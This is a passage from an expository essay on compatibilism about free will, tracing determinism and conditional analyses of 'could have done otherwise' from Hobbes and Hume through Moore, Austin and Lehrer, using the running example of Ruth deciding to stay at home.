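# Compatibilism about free will: the ability to do otherwise and self-governance

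## Determinism and two compatibilist ideas of freedom

Compatibilism is the view that free will could exist even if determinism were true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fixed everything that anyone ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes "free will" as the traditional name for a significant kind of control over one's actions. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what that control consists in. Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, was already a compatibilist. He thought that every human choice has determining causes, but that an action is still up to the agent when those causes work through her own choice and do not compel her from outside.

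Modern compatibilists disagree about what freedom is. On an ability account, an agent acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, and the compatibilist must explain this ability in a way that is compatible with determinism. On a self-governance account, an action is free when it comes in the right way from the agent's own motives, values or plans, whether or not she could have done otherwise.

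Suppose Ruth stays at home at noon because she has decided to, though the door is open and nobody is keeping her in. Suppose also that determinism is true, so the state of the world a thousand years before her birth, together with the laws of nature, already settled that she would be indoors at noon. A defender of an ability account will try to show that Ruth could still have gone out, while a defender of a self-governance account will look at where her decision came from. An incompatibilist, who thinks that free will could not exist if determinism were true, will answer that Ruth was not free, whichever approach one takes.

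### What determinism is

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* defines determinism using two propositions. P is a complete description of the universe at some past moment, say 100 million years ago, and L is the conjunction of all the laws of nature. Determinism is the thesis that P and L together entail a single future. If determinism is true, then for any truth F about what happens after that moment, such as that Ruth is at home at noon, it is impossible for P and L both to be true and F false.

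P has to describe the whole universe, because a description of any smaller region would leave out influences that have yet to arrive from outside it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Mary stays outside a little longer because Sirius, a bright blue star, has caught her eye. Its light entered the solar system only a day or so earlier, so the state of the solar system a month ago did not determine that she would stay.

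Philosophers often put the same idea in terms of possible worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* describes a possible world as a way the world could have been. Each possible world is complete down to the last detail. Lewis, an American philosopher whose work on possible worlds is used throughout this debate, offered a definition of determinism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) presents alongside the one based on entailment. On Lewis's definition, if any two possible worlds with our laws are exactly alike at one time, they are exactly alike at every time. This definition is stronger, since every world that meets it also meets the other, but not the reverse. It also shows that determinism can run backwards, with the present fixing the past. Writers on free will tend to ignore this direction because the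 past seems to be what is beyond anyone's control.

Determinism differs from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. If determinism is true, Ruth's decision to stay at home has earlier causes sufficient to produce it, but it is still a decision and it still makes a difference. Other things being equal, she would not have stayed in if she had not made it. Incompatibilists and compatibilists now widely agree on this, and so reject the picture given by Baron d'Holbach, an eighteenth-century determinist, who compared man to a swimmer carried along by the current whether or not he consents. Some fatalists argue on purely logical grounds that if it was already true yesterday that Ruth would stay at home, then she had to stay. Few philosophers accept this inference, since a thing can be true without being necessary or unavoidable.

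Determinism is also distinct from predictability, though Pierre-Simon Laplace's famous statement of determinism combined them. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore see the future as plainly as the past. Later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside a world remotely like ours could have the computing power to do this. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start also grow so fast that even a modest forecast can fail. These limits on prediction are not evidence against determinism. Nor does prediction require determinism, since people's friends can predict much of what they do whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic.

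Older writers also tended to treat determinism as equivalent to the claim that every event has a cause. But if the basic laws are probabilistic, an event may have causes that did not guarantee it, so every event could have a cause even if determinism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates another reason to keep the word "cause" out of the definition with the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. The game, his thirst and his pleasant memories of other Saturdays are sufficient for the trip only if one adds an endless list of conditions, such as that no asteroid is about to hit the house and the phone does not ring with terrible news. These causes also look more like good reasons for fetching a beer than like a threat to his freedom. The apparent threat is that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that he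 gets up.

Whether determinism is true is a disputed empirical question. The laws of quantum theory are probabilistic on the standard Copenhagen interpretation but deterministic on the many-worlds interpretation. The answer may matter less than it seems to, because particles could behave indeterministically while everything as large as a human body obeyed deterministic laws. The worry about Ruth would then be much the same.

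### Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics

Compatibilists claim that in some possible worlds determinism is true and someone has free will. They need not believe that determinism is true in our world, or that anyone in it is free. Incompatibilists hold that there are no such possible worlds, but they disagree about our own. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) believe that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Sceptics deny that we have free will. Many earlier sceptics were hard determinists, who denied it because they believed determinism was true. Other sceptics think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism classifies them separately, as "impossibilists", because they don't think determinism is what rules out free will.

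Most academic philosophers side with the compatibilists. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, last surveyed philosophers in late 2020, and 1,758 answered the question about free will. According to PhilPapers' *Free will*, the results page for that question, 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent libertarianism and 11.2 per cent the view that there is no free will. Among departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent. Only about 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey. The question also did not distinguish between kinds of compatibilism, so the results don't show how many compatibilists have an ability account in mind and how many a self-governance account.

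### Why moral responsibility is the usual test

Peter van Inwagen, the leading contemporary incompatibilist, complained in 2025 that the phrase "free will" has no settled meaning. Relating free will to moral responsibility makes the discussion more definite. A branch that falls on a car and breaks the window causes the damage, but nobody blames the branch. A person is morally responsible for something only if praise or blame for it would be appropriate, and on the dominant view, moral responsibility requires free will. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone coerces Allison into stealing a car. She does not steal it of her own free will, and we should not hold her responsible.

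Early modern philosophers used this link between freedom and responsibility to test accounts of freedom, and philosophers still do. They describe an agent who meets all of an account's conditions and ask whether she would be responsible for what she did. If intuitively she would not, the account is incomplete.

Responsibility is best taken as evidence about which kind of control matters, not as the definition of it. John Martin Fischer holds that determinism would rule out the control needed for free will but not the weaker control needed for responsibility. One could also believe in free will and still doubt, for purely ethical reasons, that anyone ever deserves blame. Some philosophers value free will for reasons other than responsibility, such as creativity, dignity, friendship and love. Many recent writers nonetheless use "compatibilism" for a claim about responsibility alone, though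 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism does not adopt this usage.

### Two short arguments for incompatibilism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) reduces the case against compatibilism to a pair of short arguments. One starts from the thought that a free agent has alternatives:

1. If someone acts of her own free will, she could have done otherwise.
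2. If determinism is true, no one can do otherwise than she actually does.
3. Therefore, if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will.

Behind it is a picture that most people recognise from their own deliberation, of a single past that branches into several possible futures, with the agent choosing among the branches. If P and L entail a single future, then with the past and the laws held in place there is only one branch. Ruth may think about going out, but no path leads there from where she is. (Incompatibilists have a more careful defence of the claim that determinism removes alternatives, the Consequence Argument, which works from our lack of control over the past and the laws.)

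The other argument makes no mention of alternatives:

1. A person acts of her own free will only if she is the ultimate source of her action.
2. If determinism is true, no one is the ultimate source of her actions.
3. Therefore, if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will.

The argument depends on the word "ultimate". Ruth is obviously a source of her staying in, just as she is the source of picking up a cup but not of her heartbeat. To be the ultimate source, she must contribute something that the action needed and that began with her, so that nothing independent of her was already sufficient for it. If determinism is true, she contributes no such thing, because conditions sufficient for everything her staying in required, including her decision, were in place before she was born. This would be a problem for her even if she had alternatives.

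Both arguments are valid, so a compatibilist has to reject a premise in each. The two families of accounts reject different premises of the argument from alternatives. Defenders of ability accounts agree that a free agent could have done otherwise but deny that determinism takes this ability away. They must explain how Ruth could have gone out when P and L entail that she stayed. Defenders of self-governance accounts deny that freedom requires alternatives at all, so they can concede that Ruth could not have gone out or leave the question open. Their position is heavily influenced by Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an action she could not have avoided.

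Compatibilists are much less divided over the argument from sources. Very few claim that a determined agent could be the ultimate source of what she does. Nearly all reply that freedom requires only that she be a source of the ordinary kind. Self-governance accounts are largely attempts to explain what that kind is and why it is enough. Defenders of ability accounts must also address this question, because alternatives alone would not make Ruth free if freedom also required her to be the ultimate source of her choice.

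### General and specific ability

Part of the difficulty about Ruth is that "could" can refer to two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player at the service line, with a ball and a racquet and nothing to stop her, can serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she can still serve in the sense that she has kept her training, but in another sense she cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses this pair of cases to separate general ability, a competence that one keeps even without a chance to use it, from specific ability, which requires both the competence and the opportunity to use it here and now. In a remark quoted in Kittle (2022), *On General and Non-General Abilities*, the philosopher Alfred Mele says that he is able to golf, but not just now, because he is in his office and it is too small to house a golf course. An agent's own condition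 can also take away a specific ability. A guitarist who is sound asleep beside his guitar has the general ability to play it but lacks the specific one.

Ruth has the general ability to walk out of a door, and determinism does not threaten that ability. But a prisoner in a locked cell can also walk as well as anyone, so he too would count as free if freedom required only a general ability, though compatibilism would then be easy to defend. Kittle finds that incompatibilists who tie freedom to alternatives, and at least some compatibilists who do so, agree that freedom requires more. They disagree about whether determinism allows Ruth the specific ability to go out at noon. In everyday terms she has it, since she is awake and well and the door is open. Incompatibilists reply that she has no real opportunity to do something that the past and the laws of nature already exclude.

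General abilities also differ in the range of circumstances they cover. In one of Kittle's examples, Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while he listens to one particular song, whereas Margot can do it while listening to any music. When they sit in silence, neither can do it, but both still have the general ability, and hers is broader. A statement that someone can do something is therefore incomplete until we know which circumstances the speaker has in mind. Much of the argument about determinism concerns whether those circumstances include the entire past and all the laws of nature.

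### What would have happened if Ruth had chosen to go out

Ability accounts rely heavily on counterfactual conditionals, statements of what would have happened if something had been different. People make and assess them all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a window would not have shattered if Suzy had not thrown a rock, but it would still have shattered if Billy had not tied his shoes.

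Most philosophers now start from Lewis's account of counterfactual statements, and according to Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), analyses that build on it have been profoundly influential. Lewis's example was "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." To judge it, we consider the possible worlds where kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that change permits, and ask whether the kangaroos topple over there. Worlds where tailless kangaroos get about on crutches are possible, but they do not count because they differ from ours more than they have to. In general, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds at all the nearest worlds where A holds.

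Determinism makes it harder to say which worlds are nearest. Suppose that Ruth actually chooses at noon to stay in, and consider a world where she chooses to go out and all our laws hold without exception. That world must differ from ours at every earlier moment too, since our past and laws together entail that she chooses to stay. Lewis thought that the nearer worlds are those that match ours exactly until shortly before noon, depart from it through a tiny event that our laws forbid, perhaps the firing of a few neurons, and then follow our laws again. He called such an event a miracle, though it breaks only our world's laws and not those of the world where it occurs. In his ranking, a long stretch of perfectly matching history outweighs one small breach of law, but not a large and widespread one. Lewis also held that some counterfactuals should come out true and others false even if determinism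 is true, and *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* endorses this view.

We can use this method to assess the sentence "If Ruth had chosen to go out, she would have gone out". At the nearest worlds where she makes that choice, the door is open and her legs work as they do here, so she goes out. The sentence is true, and determinism does not make it false. By the same method, "If Ruth had chosen to be on the Moon a minute later, she would have been there" is false. The truth of the first sentence does not imply that Ruth could have brought about a breach of the laws of nature, or that she could have made the different choice. According to the oldest ability account, this does not matter, because Ruth's ability to go out consists only in the truth of that sentence.

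## Freedom as being able to do what one chooses

The oldest ability account grew out of the simpler idea that a person is free when nothing stops her from doing what she wants. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of his political treatise *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles to motion. Even water has liberty in this sense when no bank or vessel holds it in. According to Hobbes, a man kept in bed by sickness lacks the power to move rather than liberty, because the obstacle is in his own body.

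Hobbes believed that every act of will has a cause, which has its own cause, in a chain that goes back to God. He saw no conflict between this necessity and liberty. People freely do what earlier causes have led them to will, just as water runs down its channel both freely and necessarily. He also thought that people who act out of fear can act freely. A man who throws his goods into the sea because he fears the ship will sink does so willingly, and could refuse if he had the will to, so Hobbes counted the action as free.

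But Hobbes did not think the will itself was free. He argued about this with John Bramhall, a bishop and libertarian, who held that our choices have no determining causes. Hobbes accepted the words "I can do if I will" but called "I can will if I will" an absurd speech. Pomona College's *Bramhall and Hobbes on Free Will* (2025) explains why. By "will" Hobbes meant the last appetite before an action, the one that leads someone to act. Liberty, in his view, means that nothing blocks the step from will to action. Willing is not itself an action, so there is no earlier will from which a similar step could begin.

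In "Of Liberty and Necessity", a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". He called this "hypothetical liberty" and thought that everyone has it who is not a prisoner in chains. He also thought that everyone already believes in necessity, if the word is properly understood. He argued that all we ever observe of necessity, even in physical objects, is that similar events regularly occur together and that we come to expect one from the other. Human conduct is also regular. A man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon can no more expect to find it there an hour later than he can expect it to fly away. Hume concluded that the dispute about free will was merely verbal, because this kind of regularity does not prevent anyone from acting as they choose.

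### Constraint and causation

Moritz Schlick and A. J. Ayer turned these ideas into an explicit argument in the twentieth century. Schlick led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who regarded much traditional metaphysics as confusion about language. Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?*, reports that he considered the sheer amount of writing on free will one of philosophy's greatest scandals. Ayer's version is in Ayer (1954), *Freedom and Necessity*. Their shared reasoning runs as follows:

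1. The opposite of freedom is constraint, so a person acts freely if nothing constrains her to act as she does.
2. An action can have a cause without anything constraining the agent to perform it.
3. Determinism implies only that her actions follow from earlier events and the laws of nature, and those laws describe what happens without compelling it.
4. Therefore, an action can be free even if determinism is true.

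Ayer supported the first premise with cases in which we ordinarily say that someone is not free. If a man points a pistol at my head, I can still choose to disobey him, but if I do what he wants, he has compelled me. Hobbes would have counted my obedience as free. Another person may also have such a hold over me that I obey out of habit, without deciding to. A kleptomaniac is constrained even though no one else is involved. He may deliberate about whether to steal, but he would steal no matter what he decided, whereas an ordinary thief who decided not to steal would not.

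The second premise follows from the same comparison. The thief's decision has causes, just as the kleptomaniac's theft does, but only the kleptomaniac's behaviour is independent of what he decides. In Ayer's view, only a special sort of cause makes an action unfree. An opponent may object that this is arbitrary, since all causes equally necessitate their effects. Ayer replied that all causes necessitate their effects only if "necessitate" just means "cause". If a psychoanalyst traces my behaviour to a childhood experience, she has found that people with such experiences generally go on to behave that way, not that anything is forcing me to.

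Schlick's main contribution was to the third premise. He thought that incompatibilists confuse two meanings of "law". The laws of a state prescribe what citizens must do, under threat of punishment, so they can compel people to act against their wishes. The laws of celestial mechanics only describe how planets move. Schlick thought that psychological laws likewise describe which desires people have and what they do as a result, and so cannot force anyone to act against her desires. To say that a law of nature holds universally is to say that it has no exceptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later made a similar point, remarking that "a jail without a jailer is not a jail" (quoted in Bonicalzi).

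This argument refutes one picture of determinism, in which the past forces Ruth to act as a stronger person might, but incompatibilists do not need that picture. C. A. Campbell, a libertarian at Glasgow, replied to Schlick in 1951 that the worry about determinism comes from the thought that an unbroken chain of causes leaves the agent unable to do otherwise, and has little to do with confusing two kinds of law. Even if the laws of nature only describe what happens, P and L still entail that Ruth stays in.

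Campbell also attacked Schlick's account of responsibility. Schlick justified punishment by its power to change people's motives, and he thought the responsible person was the one whose motives punishment would have to change. Campbell objected that punishment can change an animal's behaviour too, yet we do not hold animals morally responsible. He thought this was because an animal could not have acted otherwise.

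Freedom from constraint also seems insufficient for free will. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with severe psychosis acts on her wants while hallucinating, and nothing stops her, but we would hardly say she acts of her own free will. The idea that free will is freedom from constraint still has supporters, and Knowles revived a form of it in 2025.

### Hobart on undetermined actions

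Several of these writers went further and argued that freedom requires determinism. Hume had argued that because actions are brief, we can blame a person for one only if it came from something lasting in her character. If her actions had no such causes, he thought, she would be as innocent after a terrible crime as on the day she was born.

Hobart (1934; the pen name of Dickinson S. Miller) gave the fullest version of this argument in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*. When we reproach ourselves by saying "How thoughtless of me!" or "How selfish!", we treat the action as the product of a bad trait. This makes sense only if the trait helped to produce the action. If an act of will had no cause in what the person is like or cares about, Hobart argued, it would be as if a "freakish demon" had put it into her mind from outside, or as if her legs had suddenly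 carried her off where she did not prefer to go. He concluded that, to the extent that an action is undetermined, it is not hers, and we cannot praise or blame her for it.

A libertarian may answer that the self can stand back from its desires and choose among them. Hobart compared this answer to a story about a German pastor who explained to his villagers how a steam locomotive works. They nodded at every step and then asked whether there was a horse inside. A self behind the desires is like the horse, because its decisions would also need explaining. They would either be determined by its preferences or come from nowhere. Ayer similarly argued that my choice either is an accident, for which it would be irrational to blame me, or has a causal explanation.

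The dilemma's weak point is its assumption that nothing lies between determinism and chance. The philosopher of science Karl Popper called this assumption "clearly absurd", and many recent writers allow that causes can make an effect probable without guaranteeing it. Suppose Ruth's reasons made it ninety per cent likely that she would stay in, and she did. Her reasons would still explain why she stayed. Hobart could reply that the remaining ten per cent chance of going out gave her no extra control, and libertarians have to explain why it would.

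Even if Hobart was right, he showed only that indeterminism cannot make anyone free. A sceptic who thinks free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true can accept his whole argument against libertarians. The compatibilist still has to show that determined actions can be free.

### Locked rooms

The account so far does not include any ability to do something else. John Locke had already published an example that illustrates this omission in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has been longing to see, and locks the door. When the man wakes up, he is delighted with the company and gladly stays. Locke concluded that the man stays voluntarily but is not free to leave. The man is doing what he wants, and the lock does not hinder him because he never tries the door.

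Suppose Ruth's case is the same except that a neighbour has locked her door from the outside without her knowing. At noon she decides to stay at home, for the same reasons as before, and she stays. Nobody has threatened her, her decision makes a difference to what she does in the ordinary way, and the lock plays no part in producing her action. If we consider only what she does and whether anything constrained her to do it, we must give the same verdict as when the door was open, even though this time she could not have gone out.

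The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the freedom described so far "one-way", because it concerns only what a person does, not the alternatives she had. This may be enough for a defender of a self-governance account, since Ruth's staying in is just as much her own doing in both cases, but a defender of an ability account considers it only half of what freedom requires. Ayer began by accepting that someone who acts of her own free will could have acted otherwise.

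The compatibilist remedy is the conditional analysis, which holds that "she could have gone out" means "she would have gone out if she had chosen to". Hume's definition already suggests it, since he added that we may stay at rest if we choose to, and may move if we choose to. Hobbes, in his reply to Bramhall, also described a free agent as someone who can act if he has the will to act and refrain if he has the will to refrain. Neither examined at length what "could" means.

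### Moore's two senses of "could"

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, discussed free will in a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912). He had been defending a theory on which an action is right only if its consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the agent could have done, so he needed to know whether anyone ever could have done something else. He was sure that free will requires this ability in some sense, and he called using the phrase "free will" without that requirement a "mere abuse of language".

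Moore began with ordinary contrasts between things that did not happen. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but he could not have run two miles in five minutes. He did neither, yet there is plainly a difference between them. If a cat and a dog both spend the afternoon on the ground, the cat could still have climbed a tree, but the dog could not. A ship built to steam at twenty knots could have done so on a day when it went more slowly, unless, for example, its propeller was damaged. Anyone who says without qualification that nothing could have happened except what did happen denies all these differences.

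He then turned to the argument that seems to rule them out. If everything has a cause, then once the causes have occurred, nothing else can happen. Moore accepted that this follows in one sense of "could". But the word may have another sense, in which we often could have done what we did not do. Universal causation implies that we lack free will only if the sense of "could" in the argument is the one that matters for free will. Moore thought that people usually assumed this without noticing.

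He suggested that, in the other sense, "I could have walked a mile" is short for "I should have walked a mile if I had chosen to" ("should" is the old first-person form of "would"). The ship does not choose anything, but she would have steamed at twenty knots if the men on board had chosen. In this sense, the claim that someone could have done otherwise does not conflict with everything having a cause. It also gives us a reason to treat a criminal differently from someone who has caught a disease. The criminal would have avoided the crime if he had chosen to, whereas the patient would have fallen ill whatever he chose. Blame and punishment work by influencing choices, so they may prevent crimes but cannot prevent such illnesses.

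Moore knew that many readers would say Ruth is not free unless she could also have chosen to go out. He answered that there are at least two senses in which people often could have chosen differently, and that both are compatible with universal causation. In the first sense, saying that Ruth could have chosen to go out means that she would have made that choice if she had chosen to make it. This sounds like the speech that Hobbes called absurd, but Moore was thinking of the familiar efforts people make to bring themselves to a decision. Ruth might have decided to go out, for example, if she had made herself think about the fine weather. In the second sense, it was possible that she would choose to go out simply because nobody could know for certain beforehand that she would not.

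The second of these senses seems too weak to help, because our ignorance of what Ruth will choose gives her no control over it. Hobart recognised this when he insisted that "I do not know which will happen" is not "I can" at all. Moore's first sense gives her some control, but we can ask the same question about her earlier choice to make an effort.

Moore ended the chapter by admitting that he was unsure whether free will requires any sense of "could" beyond the conditional one. He could find no conclusive argument either way, and as far as he knew, nobody had been able to say exactly what that other sense would be. Later compatibilists often state the conditional analysis more confidently than he did.

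### The analysis applied to Ruth

The analysis can be stated in a single line:

S could have done A if and only if: S chooses A □→ S does A.

Here S is an agent, A is an action, and □→ forms a counterfactual conditional. The part after the colon means "if S had chosen to do A, S would have done A".

With the door open, the conditional is true by Lewis's method, so according to the analysis Ruth could have gone out. If the door is locked, her neighbour has still locked it at the nearest worlds where she chooses to go out, because a world where he had not would differ from ours in a further way that her choice does not require. At those worlds she tries the door and stays indoors, so the conditional is false and she could not have gone out. The analysis separates the two cases even though what Ruth actually thinks and does is the same in both. It also gives the right result for Locke's man,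 who would have stayed in the room even if he had chosen to leave.

Determinism does not change the verdict when the door is open. Let C be the statement that Ruth chooses at noon to go out, and let A be the statement that she goes out. P is again the description of the distant past, and L is the laws of nature.

1. Ruth in fact chooses to stay in, and stays. If determinism is true, P and L together entail that C is false and that A is false.
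2. It follows that C is false at every possible world where P and L are both true. Any world where C is true must have a different past or different laws.
3. To find out whether C □→ A is true, we look only at worlds where C is true. At all of them, either P or L is false.
4. What P and L jointly entail therefore does not settle whether A is true at those worlds.
5. At the nearest of them, the door is open and Ruth's choice leads to her walking out in the usual way. A is true there, so C □→ A is true in our world.

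We can reach the same result without Lewis's small miracles by keeping our laws intact and imagining a different past, provided that the door and Ruth's legs are as they were. Determinism excludes the combination of our past, our laws and Ruth's going out, but the conditional is about what would happen if that past or those laws were slightly different.

Hobart thought determinism even helps here. On his view, to have a power is for a law to hold. My power to lift a lamp, for example, is the law that the lamp rises when I grasp it and pull upwards. Ruth has the power to go out because she would reliably go out if she chose to. If her choices had no regular connection with her movements, we could not say that she would have gone out if she had chosen to.

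If the analysis is correct, the second premise of the argument from alternatives is false, because Ruth could have done otherwise even though determinism is true. An incompatibilist can accept every step about the conditional and still reject the analysis. She will say that C □→ A describes what would have followed from a different choice, and that its truth is not enough for an ability when the past and the laws rule out that choice. The disagreement is therefore about whether the truth of the conditional is sufficient for the ability, as the "if and only if" in the formal statement implies.

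Ayer's account of "could have acted otherwise" requires not only that the agent would have acted otherwise if she had so chosen, but also that her action was voluntary in a way that the kleptomaniac's is not, and that nobody compelled her to choose as she did. In the pistol case, a cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint would have kept it if he had chosen to, so by the simple analysis he could have refused. On Ayer's account he was still not free, because he was compelled to choose as he did.

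### Chosen, wanted or tried

Philosophers have put different verbs into the if-clause. Moore used "chosen". Schlick held that I would have acted differently if I had willed something else, and that I would have willed something else if my motives had been different. Hobart defined a power in terms of what happens when a person "sets himself in the appropriate manner" to bring something about, which is close to trying. The choice of verb matters because each one fails in different cases.

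"Wanted" is the least reliable verb to use in the conditional. Suppose that Ruth wants some fresh air but wants even more to finish a letter, so she stays in with the door open. In the ordinary sense, she wanted to go out but did not go. The conditional "if she had wanted to go out, she would have gone out" is then false, because its first part is true and its second part is false. The analysis therefore implies that she could not have gone out, which is plainly wrong. Hobart avoided this result by distinguishing a particular wish from what a person prefers on the whole. If Ruth had preferred on the whole to go out, she would have gone.

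A choice settles which of a person's competing wishes to act on, so "chosen" avoids this problem. But people do not always do what they have chosen. If Ruth chooses at eleven to go out at noon, she may fall asleep or change her mind before then, so the choice must be to act at once. Her beliefs also matter. If she wrongly thinks the door is locked, she is unlikely to choose to go out, though she might still try the handle.

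"Tried" comes closest to the action itself and applies naturally to things at which one can fail. But it needs Hobart's qualification that the person tries in the appropriate manner. If the door opens inwards and Ruth would only have pushed it, she would have tried to leave and failed, though we might still say that she could have left. "Tried" also fits badly when the question is whether she could have chosen differently, since it is unclear what trying to choose would be. For acts of will, Hobart therefore went back to wanting, and held that a person has the power to will something if she would will it when she wanted to.

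With these qualifications, all three versions give the same verdicts about Ruth. They also share the feature that critics objected to. The if-clause supposes that the agent wants, chooses or tries to do something, without requiring that the agent be capable of wanting, choosing or trying to do it, and some agents are not.

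## Counterexamples to the conditional analysis

According to the conditional analysis, a person could have done something if and only if she would have done it had she chosen to. The analysis therefore treats the conditional as both necessary and sufficient for the ability. Critics have attacked both claims, but the attacks on sufficiency are more serious because a compatibilist needs sufficiency to show that Ruth could have gone out.

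### Austin's missed putt

*Ifs and Cans* (Austin, 1956), a lecture by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, examines Moore's analysis. Its most famous objection is in a footnote. A golfer misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He tried to hole it and failed, so the sentence "if he had tried to hole it, he would have holed it" has a true first part and a false second part. On Lewis's account the whole sentence is false, since no world is nearer to ours than our own. The version of the analysis that uses "tried" therefore implies that the golfer could not have holed the putt.

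Austin was talking "about conditions as they precisely were", so it is no use replying that the golfer would have holed the putt on smoother grass. He thought that further experiments might even confirm that the golfer could have holed it that time. A determinist will object that something must have caused the miss, so the golfer could not have succeeded. Austin granted that a modern belief in scientific explanation may lead us to agree, but he thought this belief was foreign to the ordinary idea of "can", which allows that human abilities sometimes fail for no reason.

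A defender of the analysis can say that it concerns only specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities suggests this reply, on which the golfer kept his general ability to hole short putts but lacked the specific ability to hole that one. Austin was clearly talking about that particular putt. But the evidence he had in mind, the golfer's success with other putts, is what we would expect if the golfer had only the general ability.

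Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, instead gives up the claim that the conditional is necessary for the ability to do otherwise. He points out that even if determinism is true, accidents, interference and weakness of will can come between a choice and the action. A compatibilist can accept this, because if the conditional is sufficient for the ability, and determinism leaves the conditional true, then determinism leaves the ability in place. But the conditional is then no longer an analysis of what "could" means, which is what Moore wanted.

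### "I can if I choose"

Most of Austin's lecture is about grammar. He thought Moore was wrong to move from "I could have" to "I could have if I had chosen", and wrong again to move from there to "I should have if I had chosen".

Austin tested the "if" in "I can if I choose" by asking what we can infer from the sentence. "If I ran, I panted" implies, by contraposition, that if I did not pant, I did not run, but it does not imply that I panted. Nobody would infer from "I can if I choose" that if I cannot, I do not choose to, but we may infer that I can, whether I choose to or not. Austin compared "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there in any case and the speaker uses "if" only to raise the question of whether you want any. "I can squeeze through if I am thin enough" does state a condition and does not imply that I can squeeze through, so the word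 "can" is not responsible for the difference.

"Could have" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it is the past tense of "can" and means "was in a position to", and sometimes it means "would have been in a position to". Latin has a separate word for each, *potui* and *potuissem*. A Roman would have used *potui* for "I could have ruined you this morning", with or without "if I had chosen". He would have used *potuissem* if he had added "if I had had one more vote", which implies that he was not in a position to ruin anyone. "Ruth could have gone out if the door had been unlocked" likewise implies that she could not. When the door is open, "Ruth could have gone out" means that she was actually in a position to go out, and the sentence has no unstated "if" clause.

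This removes one reason for believing the analysis, the idea that every "could have" contains a hidden "if". It does not refute the formal version, C □→ A, which replaces "could" with a statement about what Ruth would have done. Austin complained that "I should have walked a mile if I had chosen" sounds like a boast about carrying out one's decisions, not a remark about one's powers. But he granted that it was somewhat plausible that "I could have done it" means "I should have succeeded if I had tried", and he used the putt example to argue against this reading.

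He also found a gap in the reasoning of his colleague P. H. Nowell-Smith, who had defended a similar analysis. Nowell-Smith observed that it would be very odd if Smith had the ability to run a mile, the opportunity, and a stronger motive for running than for anything else, and still did not run. Let p stand for the ability, q for the opportunity, r for the motive and s for the running. The observation gives us:

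p → ((q ∧ r) → s)

Nowell-Smith concluded that "Smith can run a mile" means that he will run it if he has the opportunity and the motive. For that he also needed the converse:

((q ∧ r) → s) → p

This does not follow. If it did, the same reasoning would prove that having a motive simply means acting whenever one has the ability and the opportunity, which is absurd. The missing converse is a form of the claim that the conditional is sufficient for the ability. Within a few years, other philosophers argued that this claim is false.

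### Agents who cannot choose

Roderick Chisholm, an American libertarian, stated the objection simply in 1964. Suppose a man shoots someone but would not have fired if he had chosen not to. It does not follow that he could have held his fire, because he may have been unable to choose not to shoot. Inferring the ability from the conditional requires the further premise that he could have made the other choice.

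Keith Lehrer supplied a case in 1968. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets, some of them small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he does not choose to take one. His description of the case can be set out in steps:

1. If he had chosen to take a red sweet, he would have taken one.
2. Unless he chooses to take one, he is unable to.
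3. He does not choose to take one.
4. Therefore, he is unable to take one.

Since the first three statements are consistent, the conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability. Lehrer thought the same pattern would defeat any conditional analysis of ability, whatever its if-clause. A defender could deny that the three statements are consistent, because the analysis implies that they can't all be true. The argument therefore depends on the aversion being believable, which it very much is.

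The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism gives the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a dog with blond hair. On her sixteenth birthday her father, who does not know this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, so the conditional analysis implies that she was able to. But she was not, because she could not have wanted to. Locke's man in the locked room also does what he wants although he has no alternative, but the analysis gives the right answer about him, because the lock would keep him in even if he wanted to leave.

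Peter van Inwagen made the same point with the example of Smith, a man in a coma. Smith cannot get out of bed, yet it seems true that he would if he wanted to, because if he wanted to, he would not be in a coma.

### Ruth with a phobia

Suppose now that Ruth's door is open but she has a phobia of being outdoors. Her dread is so strong that she cannot bring herself to choose to go out. It affects only her choice, and would not stop her from going out if she chose to. At noon she decides to stay in, and stays.

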